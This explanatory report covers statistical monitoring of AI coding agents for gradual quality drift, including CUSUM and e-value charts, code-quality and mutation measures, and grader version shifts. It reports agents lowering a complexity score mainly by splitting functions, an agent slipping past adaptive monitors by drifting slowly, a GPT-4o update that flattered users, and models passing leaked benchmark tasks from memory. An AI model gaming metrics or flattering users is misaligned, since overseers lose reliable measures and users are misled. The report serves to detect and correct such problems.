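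The likelihood ratio of 3% to 2% is an e-value, so the company can use it as a bet. The natural logarithm of 20 is 3.0, so if the rate is 3% from the first week, a $1 stake grows to $20 in about seven weeks. If the drift begins after 50 healthy weeks, the company has by then lost nearly its whole stake and needs about 50 more weeks to reach $20. It can shorten that delay by dividing the first dollar among all possible starting weeks, for instance by reserving 1/(*s*(*s* + 1)) of it for bets that begin in week *s*. The bet on week 51 then starts with 1/2,652 of a dollar and takes about 25 weeks to reach $20. This is longer than CUSUM's 13 weeks because the false-alarm guarantee never expires.

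A *confidence sequence* uses the same mathematics to give a range for the rate each week. The chance that the true rate ever falls outside its range is at most 5%, so the auditor can stop reading as soon as the range is narrow enough. This helps when measuring a baseline. It is less useful for noticing drift if the range describes the average over the whole record, since 50 weeks at 2% and 13 weeks at 3% average only 2.2%.

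Published comparisons differ widely on how much longer it takes to reach a decision with methods that stay valid under repeated checking. *Evidence Before Expansion* (2026) examines systems that must decide whether changing data call for a new specialised sub-model. On borderline cases, repeated ordinary confidence intervals led to a decision in 64% of runs, although either answer was about equally likely to be right, while valid methods deferred the decision in 90% to 97% of runs. On clear cases, the valid methods took 1.8 to 2.6 times as long, but one version based on e-values took only 20% longer. Farran monitors whether a model's stated probabilities match what happens, and found detection rates competitive with the strongest alternatives but much longer delays when the drift affected only part of the data.

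These guarantees apply to a specific hypothesis, which may not be the one the operator cares about. According to *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026), some anytime-valid monitors test whether the distribution of a model's scores has changed at all, so they can raise an alarm over a change that causes no extra errors. Others test the error rate but assume that the deployed model stays fixed. The paper instead tests whether every version in use keeps its error rate within a preset allowance, which better suits a company that updates its agents every few weeks.

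### Choosing the baseline

Many dashboards compare this week with the last four. This is a serious mistake when the rise is gradual, because the baseline rises too. Suppose the defect rate climbs by 0.05 percentage points a week. This week's rate is then only 0.125 points above the average of the last four. In 200 reads that is a quarter of a defect, while chance typically moves the count by about 2. The gap stays the same however long the rise continues, so the comparison may never raise a justified alarm, even as the rate goes from 2% to 4.6% over a year.

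With a fixed baseline of 2%, the gap keeps growing, and the same CUSUM would raise the alarm after about 26 weeks, when the rate is about 3.3%. The alarm is slow because the first ten weeks of the rise add almost nothing to the total.

In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) found in simulations that charts with fixed baselines flag agents for legitimately learning from their environment. Charts that adapt avoid this, but an agent that changes its behaviour slowly enough can escape them. The researchers proved this second weakness for the adaptive charts they studied, and they conjecture that every monitor has one weakness or the other. The conjecture seems plausible for a monitor that uses only the numbers, but a company also knows when it has deliberately changed something and can move the baseline only then.

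In practice, that means a written rule that whenever the company deliberately adopts a new model, it measures a new baseline, records who approved it, and compares it with both the first baseline and the previous one. Otherwise, five approved updates, each a quarter of a point worse than the last, would add up to more than the drift in the example without triggering an alarm on any chart.

The baseline also has to be accurate. After 5,000 reads, a measured rate of 2% has a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points. If the true rate was 2.4% all along, the CUSUM will raise a false alarm about every 85 weeks, and staff will look for a cause that doesn't exist.

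### When the work itself changes

A chart of the raw count would also raise an alarm if the company's risky tasks doubled, as in the earlier example, even though the agents were no worse.

To prevent this, the company works out how many defects it should expect from the week's sample. With 20 risky traces at a defect rate of 11% and 180 routine ones at 1%, it expects 20 × 0.11 + 180 × 0.01, or 4. With 40 risky and 160 routine ones, it expects 6. If *O* is the observed number and *E* the expected number, a CUSUM that looks for a 50% rise in every kind of task adds

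*O* × ln 1.5 − 0.5 × *E*

In a week with 6 defects, this adds 0.43 if the company expected 4 and subtracts 0.57 if it expected 6.

The company should adjust only for features that exist before the agent starts, such as the type of task or the part of the program concerned. It should not adjust for the length of the trace, even though long runs have more defects. An agent that gets worse may also need longer runs, and the adjustment would then hide the drift.

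*Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) goes further with a method for monitoring credit-risk models. It treats the number of defaults each month as given and tests only whether they fell on the loans the model had rated risky. A recession that raises all defaults alike therefore causes no alarm. For the company, the same method would show whether defects had moved to unexpected kinds of task, but by design it would ignore a uniform rise in the defect rate from 2% to 3%.

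### Watching many slices at once

A single chart for the whole company can hide a sharp local change. Suppose the company has 20 teams with 500 tasks each, and one team causes all 100 extra defects. Its defect rate jumps from 2% to 22%, while the company's overall rate rises only to 3%. Li found the same effect in an experiment where quality fell for only one topic. With the expensive judge scoring 10%, 20% or 30% of the items, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected the drop, but a monitor that tested each topic separately did.

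Using more charts produces more false alarms. If each of 20 charts raises one every 350 weeks, the company gets one about every 17 weeks. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted false-alarm rate among the charts. To keep the overall rate at one every 350 weeks, each chart may raise a false alarm only every 7,000 weeks, which raises the CUSUM limit from 5.9 to about 8.9.

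With 10 reads a week from each team, a chart designed for a jump to 22% would reach that limit in about three weeks. If the drift affected all teams equally, a team's chart designed for a rise to 3% would take about 400 weeks, because a twentieth of the sample provides a twentieth of the evidence. The company therefore needs both the overall chart and the team charts. It also has to choose the slices beforehand, because someone who looks through hundreds of them after a bad week will find one that looks terrible.

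### A cumulative sum inside one run

Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, applies CUSUM to agent traces, but to the steps of a single run. A small predictor, fitted only on healthy runs, forecasts measurements of the agent's next step, such as the content of its output, its uncertainty about each word, and its tool use. The chart adds up the prediction errors:

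*S*_*t* = max(0, *S*_*t*−1 + *z*(*q*_*t*) − *κ*)

Here *q*_*t* is the size of the error at step *t*, *z* puts it on a common scale, and *κ* is the allowance. The calculation takes about 0.2 milliseconds per step, far less time than it would take to have a second model judge each step.

Dubey tested the monitor and several variants on 2,823 runs. As with weekly counts, accumulating evidence helps more when a fault has time to develop. The monitor's detection rate was 40 percentage points higher than that of a method without memory when a run continued for nine or more steps after the fault began, but only 9 points higher when it continued for three or fewer. The monitor often caught agents that were repeating themselves but seldom caught ones that had read the wrong document.

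An alarm from this chart means one run is going wrong. It doesn't show whether June's runs are worse than May's, and if they were all slightly worse, each could stay below the alarm limit. The company could chart the number of alarms per week, but it would have to check that the monitor stayed calibrated. When Dubey fitted the monitor to one model's runs and used it on another's, it ranked failures no better than chance and raised an alarm on 75% of healthy runs. Refitting it on the new model's own runs fixed this. But regular refitting on recent runs would bring back the moving baseline, since the standard for a healthy run would fall as the runs gradually got worse.

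### How developers have noticed real drops in quality

Two of Anthropic's own accounts show how long real declines last. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs in the systems that run Anthropic's models, and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) describes three changes to the company's programming agent and related products.

| Change | Introduced | Fixed or reversed | Reach |
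|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | From 4 September | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Corrupted output, such as stray Thai characters | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | Some requests to three models |
| Faulty choice of the next word | 25–26 August 2025 | 4 and 12 September | Haiku 3.5, possibly two other models |
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | Users who kept the default |
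| Earlier reasoning repeatedly deleted | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | Sessions resumed after an idle hour |
| Instruction to write less | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | Three models in the programming agent |

In both years, the first warning came from user reports, which Anthropic initially couldn't distinguish from normal variation in feedback. In 2025 the reports began in early August, and the company opened an investigation late that month, about three weeks after the first bug. On 29 August a routine change to how traffic was distributed sent many more requests to the wrong servers. Complaints jumped the same day, but staff didn't immediately connect the two. About 30% of the Claude Code users active in the period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

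Anthropic gives several reasons why its evaluations missed the bugs. The scores were noisy, and Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a run affected by a bug could still end in a correct answer. Each bug also had different symptoms on different platforms, which made the failures look random, and privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the affected conversations. The company has since developed more sensitive evaluations and decided to run them continuously on live systems.

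The invented company's audit would have done worse than the users at catching the first bug. Even if every misrouted request had come out defective, a bug that misrouted 0.8% of requests would raise a 2% defect rate only to about 2.8%. With 200 reads a week, the CUSUM would need about 22 weeks to detect that increase. A developer with millions of requests can draw a much larger sample, but it has to choose the sample size before the bug appears.

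The three 2026 cases had different causes. Anthropic deliberately reduced the default reasoning to shorten long waits. Its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence, but it misjudged how much users would mind. The bug that deleted reasoning got past human and automated code review, several kinds of test and staff use of the product, partly because two unrelated changes hid it internally. The instruction to write less passed weeks of testing. One evaluation showed a 3% drop only after engineers removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. Anthropic now runs a broad set for every change to that prompt. Because each change affected different users at different times, the combined effect looked like a general decline. A separate chart for each product version and setting would have distinguished the changes better than a single company-wide average.

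OpenAI had a similar experience with its programming agent Codex. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports growing public complaints around the launch of a new model on 15 September 2025, with no immediate sign of trouble in the main product metrics or staff use. A full-time team investigated in late October and found no single large cause, but it did find slightly worse results on some older hardware and a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence in less than 0.25% of sessions. Users were also connecting more tools, and more sessions were running long enough for the model to summarise and clear its own history, which lowers accuracy. Part of the apparent decline was therefore a change in task mix, which a raw average can't distinguish from a worse agent.

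A large, sudden change is much easier to notice than slow drift. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts and anger. OpenAI released the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

The clearest published case of slow drift is a harmless habit. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Staff measured this only because users had complained about the model's overfamiliar tone and a safety researcher asked them to include the word in the check. The level didn't look alarming, so the habit kept growing over later releases. The first real clue came after GPT-5.4, when a breakdown by setting showed that responses in the optional "Nerdy" personality were 2.5%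 of the total but contained 66.7% of the uses of "goblin", a rate nearly 80 times as high as in other responses. Training for that personality had rewarded metaphors with such creatures, and the habit had spread to other settings. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it used such words even more.

A developer might want to chart user complaints, since users raise so many of these alarms, but the baseline for complaints drifts too. The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita's *ChatGPT kiedyś odpowiadał lepiej?* reports on a study by Zihan Chen, Di Zhu and Lei Nico Zheng of more than 1.2 million votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two anonymous models. For the same pairs of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. New users' first votes were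 also harsher than those of new users a year earlier, so boredom with the site can't be the whole explanation. To correct for this drift, the developer could also have some users rate answers from an unchanged older model, and subtract the change in those ratings from the change in ratings of the current model.

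## Tracking the quality of agent-written code over time

People can take even longer to complain about badly built code than about a bug, because a program can work well for months before it becomes hard to extend. An auditor can measure agent-written code directly instead of waiting for complaints. Version-control systems keep every earlier state of a program, so the auditor can apply a new measure to last year's code as easily as to this week's.

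### What an auditor can measure

Developers usually submit a change as a *pull request*, which becomes part of the program once someone merges it. A *revert* is a later change that undoes a merged one. The table compares six measures, with rough times and costs that depend on the size of the program.

| Measure | Drift it can show | How soon | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicated lines | Agents copy code instead of reusing it | At each merge | Minutes of computing |
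| Complexity in large functions | Agents keep adding cases to the same functions | At each merge | Minutes of computing |
| Lines rewritten soon after merging | New code doesn't fit or doesn't work | Weeks to months | Hours of computing, plus staff time to find out why |
| Reverts | Faults bad enough for staff to withdraw a change | Days to weeks | Almost nothing |
| Defects found after release | Faults that got past tests and review | Weeks to years | Staff time to trace each defect |
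| Mutation score | Tests catch fewer faults | As soon as the tests exist | Hours of computing or more |

Static analysis tools measure duplication and complexity by examining code without running it. The usual measure of complexity is *cyclomatic complexity*, the number of independent paths through a function. A function with no branches scores 1, and each condition or loop adds one. The tools also flag known bad patterns with warnings. To check whether a warning was later fixed, *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) matches it by its rule and the surrounding code, because line numbers shift as a file changes.

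Rewritten lines are easy to count but hard to interpret. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, followed 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests and analysed their survival in 88 ways, varying choices such as whether renaming a variable counts as a change. In 15 of 22 comparisons across repositories, code from Devin, an agent that works without supervision, was changed sooner than human code. But those 15 treated every line as independent. When the researchers accounted for lines in the same repository changing together, only 3 of the 22 still showed a difference, no more than when they shuffled the labels. Code from supervised agents, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to last longer than human code.

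Rahman and colleagues re-ran five published study designs on their data and found that a single methodological choice was enough to change each result. A company that tracks rewritten lines over time therefore has to keep its method fixed. Even then, lines that survive for a long time aren't necessarily good, since lines also survive in projects that nobody maintains. Some of the earliest warnings about rewritten code came from GitClear, which sells code analytics. Its reports suggested that developers revise AI-assisted code more often. Because the reports measured total changes across millions of lines, they are a reason to investigate but weak evidence about the cause.

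Defects found after release are closer to what the company cares about, but tracing them is error-prone. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier work in which a third of bug reports were mislabeled. In another study, a standard method for tracing a bug to the change that introduced it gave different answers for 6% to 13% of fixes when only its way of comparing file versions changed.

### Testing the tests

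Agents often write the tests for their own code, so the tests can weaken along with the code. *Mutation testing* measures this by making small deliberate faults, such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to", and running the tests on each altered copy, or *mutant*. If a test fails, it has "killed" the mutant. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) gives two useful formulas:

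mutation score = killed mutants / viable mutants

kill rate among reached mutants = killed mutants / mutants on code that the tests run

Suppose a tool makes 500 viable mutants of the invented company's payment code. The tests reach 450 of them and kill 400, so the mutation score is 80% and the kill rate among reached mutants is 89%. Six months later the tests still reach 450 mutants but kill only 350. Line coverage, the share of lines that the tests run, may be unchanged, but the mutation score has fallen to 70%. *MuMuTestUp* (2026) also distinguishes between reaching and killing a mutant when deciding on repairs. If no test reaches a mutant, a new test is needed. If a mutant survives on tested code, the likely problem is weak assertions, the statements that compare a result with the expected one.

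Mutation testing needs a lot of computing because the tests have to run again for every mutant, but sampling the mutants reduces the amount. The sample-size formula used earlier shows that about 420 random mutants give 80% power to detect a fall in the share of mutants the tests catch from a known 80% to 75%. At two minutes of testing per mutant, that takes 14 hours of computing. The company would need more mutants if many of them were in the same few functions, just as it would need more traces if many came from the same project.

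The mutation score can also overstate how good the tests are. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026) points out that a mutant that crashes the program counts as killed even if no test checks the program's output. An easy additional measure is the share of tests that still pass after a tool replaces the code with an empty stub, because those tests check almost nothing.

### How agents' code changes as they build on it

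*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that code can get worse without any change of model. In this benchmark, agents built 20 programs over a total of 93 checkpoints, repeatedly extending their own work. At each checkpoint, the agent received a new specification and its own earlier code, but had no memory of writing it and no access to the tests. One program starts as a tool for searching Python files and later has to handle other languages, so an agent that built the first version around Python alone has to rework it.

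The benchmark has two measures of quality. *Structural erosion* is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complex functions. Each function *f* has a mass based on its cyclomatic complexity, CC, and its number of source lines, SLOC:

mass(*f*) = CC(*f*) × √SLOC(*f*)

erosion = total mass of functions with CC above 10 / total mass of all functions

*Verbosity* is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 rules for wasteful code:

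verbosity = (wasteful lines ∪ duplicated lines) / all lines

The symbol ∪ means that a line with both faults counts once.

For example, suppose a program has 20 small functions, each with complexity 4 and 25 lines, and one large function with complexity 20 and 100 lines. Each small function has a mass of 20 and the large one has a mass of 200, so erosion is 200/600, or 33%. If agents keep adding cases to the large function until it has complexity 40 and 225 lines, its mass reaches 600 and erosion rises to 60%, though every test may still pass.

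Erosion rose in 80% of the runs and verbosity in 89.8%. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 expanded a program's main function from 84 lines to 1,099 and raised its complexity from 29 to 285. None of the 11 models passed every test at every checkpoint of any program.

For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues tracked 20 human-maintained Python repositories and describe their quality as flat, but their detailed figures show a smaller contrast with agents than that suggests. Erosion rose in 55% of the human repositories, compared with 79% of agent runs in the same comparison. Verbosity rose in 67% of the repositories, and its median growth was 25%, compared with 43% for agents. Besides authorship, the two groups differ in that the repositories are mature projects sampled over long histories, while the agents started from nothing and added a major feature at every checkpoint.

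A later version of the benchmark has 36 programs, 196 checkpoints and a panel of 473 human repositories. About three quarters of agent runs worsened on each measure. Erosion grew by an average of 0.026 per checkpoint in agent runs and 0.005 in human repositories, so the difference persisted in the larger sample.

The later version also tests whether erosion predicts the pass rate and cost of the next checkpoint. Erosion had almost no correlation with the pass rate (−0.018) and only a weak one with cost (0.167). The number of lines of code correlated more strongly with both (−0.212 and 0.502). No program had more than eight checkpoints, which may be too few for bad structure to cause harm. For now, an auditor who charts erosion should also chart program size, and shouldn't assume that a rise in erosion will lead to failures.

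Instructions to write cleaner code cut initial verbosity by about a third for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3 Codex, but both measures then climbed as fast as before. If the company adopted such a prompt, its chart would drop once and then rise again at the same rate. Staff who looked only at the level might think they had solved the problem.

### What happened in real projects

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer wanted to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. Among developers active for at least three months, the average rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly, and the merge rate went from 91% to 85%. The researchers call the merge rate essentially flat, but the share of pull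 requests that failed to merge rose from 9% to 15%. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly but can't rule out that it suffered.

Studies that measure the code itself are less reassuring. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, examined open-source projects before and after they adopted the AI code editor Cursor. Code complexity rose by 41.6% and static-analysis warnings by 30.3%, and both increases lasted. The gain in speed was significant only in the first two months.

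*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) found that complexity rose by 35% after projects adopted a coding agent as their first AI tool, and by 43% in projects that had already used an AI editor. It found no significant change in duplicated lines, whereas duplication accounted for most of the growing verbosity in SlopCodeBench. In *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026), complexity rose by 52.7% in projects that scored lowest for their AI practices and by 26.7% in the others. Projects chose these practices themselves, so better-run projects may have had smaller increases anyway.

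Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, compared commits (saved changes) with releases, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. Developers who adopted every kind of AI coding tool, up to autonomous agents, made 180% more commits but only 30% more releases. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew but their total use didn't. They attribute the gap between commits and releases to the human work that remains, such as review. They could measure quality only indirectly, so their results don't show that the extra code was bad.

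Their results do show why an auditor has to choose the denominator of a defect rate carefully. Suppose a project goes from 100 commits, 10 releases and 20 reported bugs a month to 280 commits, 13 releases and 30 bugs. Bugs per commit fall from 0.20 to 0.11, while bugs per release rise from 2.0 to 2.3. If agents split work into more commits, bugs per commit can fall without any improvement for users.

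### Why merges and reverts can miss a decline

The findings of He and colleagues are compatible with rising complexity, because merge and revert rates measure whether people accept code, while structural measures describe the code later developers will have to work with. A reviewer can reasonably accept a working change that makes a large function slightly larger.

Pull requests may also become easier to get accepted. At the company He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, but the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. A merge rate of 85% in 2026 therefore isn't comparable to the same rate in 2024.

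Other studies disagree about whether AI-written code gets less scrutiny. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests by people working with AI closed without explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), covering 224 organisations, found a typical gap of 8.1 percentage points between review rates for AI and other pull requests, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments than human ones. He et al. also found about 9% more human comments on AI-authored pull requests than on others by the same author in the same month. Even if reviewers treat AI and human code alike at any given time, they could be reviewing all code less closely than a year before, which could distort a chart of merge rates.

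Looser review should eventually produce more reverts, as He and colleagues point out, but only if somebody notices the fault and chooses to withdraw the change. Suppose the invented company's staff revert 10% of defective changes. When the defect rate rises from 2% to 3%, reverts rise from 20 to 30 a week, and a CUSUM chart would detect the increase in about three weeks with almost no effort. But agents also make repairs easy. If staff start patching faults instead, and revert only 6.7% of defective changes at the 3% defect rate, the count stays at 20 and the chart misses the rise in defects.

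He and colleagues found a possible sign of such a shift. They estimate that, at the April 2026 level of AI use, reverts per developer had grown 1.4 times and bug fixes per developer 2.6 times. They couldn't tell whether the fixes were for old faults or for faults in new AI-written code. The company should chart fixes alongside reverts and, if fixes start to rise, trace a sample of them back to their causes.

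Structural measures miss some problems too. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) found that most of these measures looked similar whether later changes built on agent or human code. The important differences could be in behaviour. For example, an agent's code might return an empty value where a person's code would raise an error, and later code that expects the error could fail. Complexity and duplication scores wouldn't show this difference.

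### Age, size and mixed authorship

Programs tend to become more complex as they age, with or without AI, and total complexity grows whenever anyone adds code. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* adjusts for the age and size of each repository. These adjustments are necessary, but adjusting for size can hide part of the agents' effect, because agents may make a program harder to maintain partly by adding extra code.

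A company's average erosion can rise even if no project gets worse, because the company starts new projects with higher erosion. Comparing each project with its own past avoids this problem. New projects have little past, so the company can compare them with earlier projects at the same age.

It is also hard to tell whether a person or an agent wrote a piece of code, because people edit agents' code before merging it and agents extend functions that people wrote. Rahman and colleagues had to rely on records of which agent was credited with a pull request, while He and colleagues used the company's own "created by AI" label, which may favour safer changes. An auditor looking for drift can chart the quality of all new and changed code without first settling who wrote it, and then investigate who or what caused any decline.

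### When agents work towards the measure

If a complexity score detects bad code, a company may want to show the score to its agents to help them improve. *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) tested this on four models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. Each time an agent changed some code, a tool listed any changed function with a complexity above 6 and asked the agent to simplify it. On SlopCodeBench's programs, this removed nearly all the erosion that remained when agents received only a general reminder. For GPT-6 Luna, erosion fell from about 0.70 to almost zero.

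Much of this improvement came from splitting functions. When the researchers put functions used only once back into the code that called them, just 8% to 18% of the reduction remained for three of the models. In the earlier example, an agent can split the function with complexity 40 into five functions with complexity of about 9 each, which lowers erosion from 60% to zero even though every branch is still there.

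Total branching also fell by 14% to 21% for those three models, so the changes weren't purely cosmetic. Small functions can also be easier to read and test. But Chapados and colleagues detected no gain in correctness for any model, and one analysis suggested a small loss on SlopCodeBench when agents received both complexity and test-coverage reports.

Even a reminder with no measurements can change the series. One such reminder lowered Claude Haiku 5.5's erosion by 0.383, and adding complexity reports lowered it by only another 0.045. The company should therefore record changes to its agents' instructions on the same chart as the code measures.

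Other measures of code quality can get worse while the targeted one improves. In *From Cosmetic to Structural* (2026), agents raised a code-health score but introduced coupling problems, in which parts of a program depend too heavily on one another. When *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) had agents improve the same code repeatedly, most of the improvement came in the first pass, and later passes added code and coupling with little further benefit.

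A company can still give agents these measures if it keeps others for the audit. For example, it could show agents the complexity limit but chart total branching, coupling and verbosity without showing them those scores. Similarly, if agents see which mutants survived mutation testing so that they can strengthen their tests, the auditor should score the new tests on a fresh set of mutants.

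## Checking that the tests and graders have not drifted

Companies also track their agents with evaluations, which are sets of tasks scored by automatic tests or by a *grader*, a model that marks the answers. Suppose the invented company runs its agents on the same 500 tasks every month, and they pass 400, or 80%. Six months later, the agents may have got worse even if the score is still 80%. For example, 100 of the tasks may have leaked into the training data of a newer model, which passes all of those from memory but only 300 of the other 400, or 75%, so the total is still 400.

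The score could also hide a decline in the agents' performance if staff replace old tasks with easier ones, or if a new version of the grader is more lenient. If the grader becomes stricter, or a software update breaks some of the tests, the score falls even though the agents haven't changed, and the company may withdraw a good model because of a false alarm.

### Rescoring an anchor set

An *anchor set* is a fixed set of items with trusted labels. The grader scores the set again at regular intervals. Here each item is a task with an agent's finished answer and an expert's verdict on it. Because the answers and verdicts stay the same, a shift in the scores larger than the grader's usual variation must come from a change in the grader. The company should rescore the set after every change to the grader's model or prompt, and also on a schedule, because a provider can change a hosted model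 without notice. Having experts label 200 answers would cost $10,000 once, and each rescoring would cost $200.

Li tested this method on simulated streams of 1,200 chat answers. After answer 300, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the grader, which raised average marks by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchors and one rescored after every fifth answer, the monitor detected the change in all 60 runs, typically about 500 answers (100 anchor scores) after it happened. With 50 anchors and one rescored after every twentieth answer, it detected the change in only 4 runs. In that setting, the grader rescored only about 45 anchors after the change, too few to reveal such a small shift.

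When a grader becomes stricter, the marks for current work fall too, so a product alarm may go off before the anchors show that the grader has changed. Li gave the grader a stricter prompt and had the monitor wait for another 300 answers after a product alarm before reporting the product as the cause. If an anchor alarm followed in that time, the monitor reported the grader instead. It identified the grader change in 110 of 120 runs, compared with 91 when it waited for only 50 answers. In half of these runs the product had also got worse, and the monitor wasn't designed to report both changes. A company that finds a fault in its grader therefore still has to check the product again.

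Anchor labels can go out of date. If the company starts requiring a security check that its experts did not consider when they labelled the anchors, a grader that correctly applies the new rule will not match the old labels. Experts then need to label the anchors again.

### Running the old and new graders side by side

When the company replaces its grader, it should have both versions mark the same recent answers. Suppose they mark 200.

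| | New grader passes | New grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old grader passes | 150 | 10 | 160 |
| Old grader fails | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 170 | 30 | 200 |

The pass rate rises from 80% to 85% on identical answers. If the new grader were no more lenient overall than the old one, their 30 disagreements should split about evenly, though a split at least as uneven as 20 to 10 would still occur by chance about 10% of the time. At this rate of disagreement, the company would need about 470 answers for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point shift, and having both graders mark them would cost $940. If each grader marked a separate sample, each would need about 900 answers, because the two samples would also differ in quality by chance.

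The graders agree on 170 of the 200 answers, or 85%, but some of that agreement is luck. Two graders that passed 80% and 85% of answers at random would agree on 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15, or 71%. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Kappa here is (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71), or 0.48. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance, so these graders are about halfway between. A new grader that passed everything would agree with the old one on 80% of the answers but have a kappa of 0.

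Kappa also depends on how common failures are. The company's model reviewer, with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%, would have a kappa of 0.75 with a perfect expert if 20% of traces contained defects. At the company's usual 2%, the same reviewer's kappa would be 0.36. The company should therefore compare kappas only between sets with a similar share of failures, and ideally on the same anchor set. It also needs to compare the graders' pass rates, because kappa doesn't show which grader is more lenient.

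Experts can mark the 30 disputed answers for $1,500 to find out which version is right more often. They should also mark a random sample of the other 170, because both versions may make the same mistake.

### How model graders change between versions

A newer version of a grader can be more lenient than the one it replaces, although many developers assume it will be stricter. Zhang and Yang (2026) tested this assumption in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* by having successive versions of three open models mark machine-learning research proposals with known defects. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3 standard deviations of the scores. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals but more lenient on strong ones. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same mark but wrote a different justification for each.

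Zhang and Yang recommend a different response to each kind of change. If the new grader is uniformly more lenient or strict, the company can adjust the marks. If the grader ranks the answers differently, no adjustment will restore the old order, so the company has to re-mark its earlier work or keep the old grader. The company shouldn't use a grader that gives almost everything the same mark. Zhang and Yang estimate that about 200 calls on an anchor set are enough to tell these cases apart.

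When Mistral-Small 3.2 replaced 3.1, 59% of the proposals selected as the top 30% changed. But two runs of the same version also selected different proposals, and the new version added only 14 percentage points to that turnover. A company should therefore run its old grader twice on the same answers before attributing differences to the new one.

Anchor sets can also give a wrong estimate of the size of a change. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, it was stricter by 0.45 standard deviations on 48 anchors and by 0.73 on the wider pool of proposals. The two versions put 12.5% of the anchors on opposite sides of the cut-off, compared with 33% of the wider pool. For Gemma, the anchors overstated the shift. The company can therefore use anchors to detect a change, but it should measure the size on a random sample of real work.

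A grader may also have been trained on the anchors. Qwen 3.6 recognised 29% of the proposals from their titles, compared with 12% for Qwen 3.5. Zhang and Yang call this their weakest finding because the recognised proposals were also older and better, but it is still a good reason to keep anchors private.

The wording of the prompt can also affect the marks. Paraphrasing it restored some of the variety in Mistral-Small 3.2's marks but had no effect on 3.1's. When Zhang and Yang gave the graders a list of defects that belonged to a different proposal, even sound proposals got lower marks, and Qwen 3.5 was about three times as susceptible as Qwen 3.6. A company that shows its grader an agent's self-assessment or another reviewer's comments should expect their tone to affect the marks, possibly to a different degree after each update. But shortening the proposals or removing their rhetoric didn't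 change the gap between the Gemma versions, so writing style doesn't explain every difference.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, found similar instability in essay marking. All five version changes tested shifted the marks, by up to 133 points out of 1,000. A school that changed its grader between two terms could have seen its students' results fall by 133 points even though their writing hadn't changed. Adjusting the marks with human-marked essays removed almost all of that false decline. The twelve graders tested had similar correlations with human marks, between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average marks differed by up to 219 points. Correlation measures whether graders rank essays alike, so it can't show that one is much harsher.

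Rescoring 20 essays was enough to catch four of the five changes, while the smallest change needed about 100. These samples are far smaller than the 470 answers in the company's example because a mark out of 1,000 carries more information than a pass or fail, and because most of the shifts were large. One of the models became unavailable during the study. Once its old grader is gone, a company can't run it beside the new one, though it can still compare the new marks with saved ones.

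*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) reports drift between versions of models that review scientific papers. The drift persisted under three changes to the prompt and the software used to call the models. The paper recommends keeping the model version fixed and checking any pass mark against current human decisions for each new version. These checks could be needed often, since Anthropic released five versions of its Opus model between February and September 2026.

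### Faults in the tests themselves

Even automatic tests can reject correct work or accept faulty work. In 2026, audits of three widely used benchmarks found many such errors.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. A model reads a description of a bug and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of about 82 problems (59.4%). In one case, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", but that name wasn't in the description.

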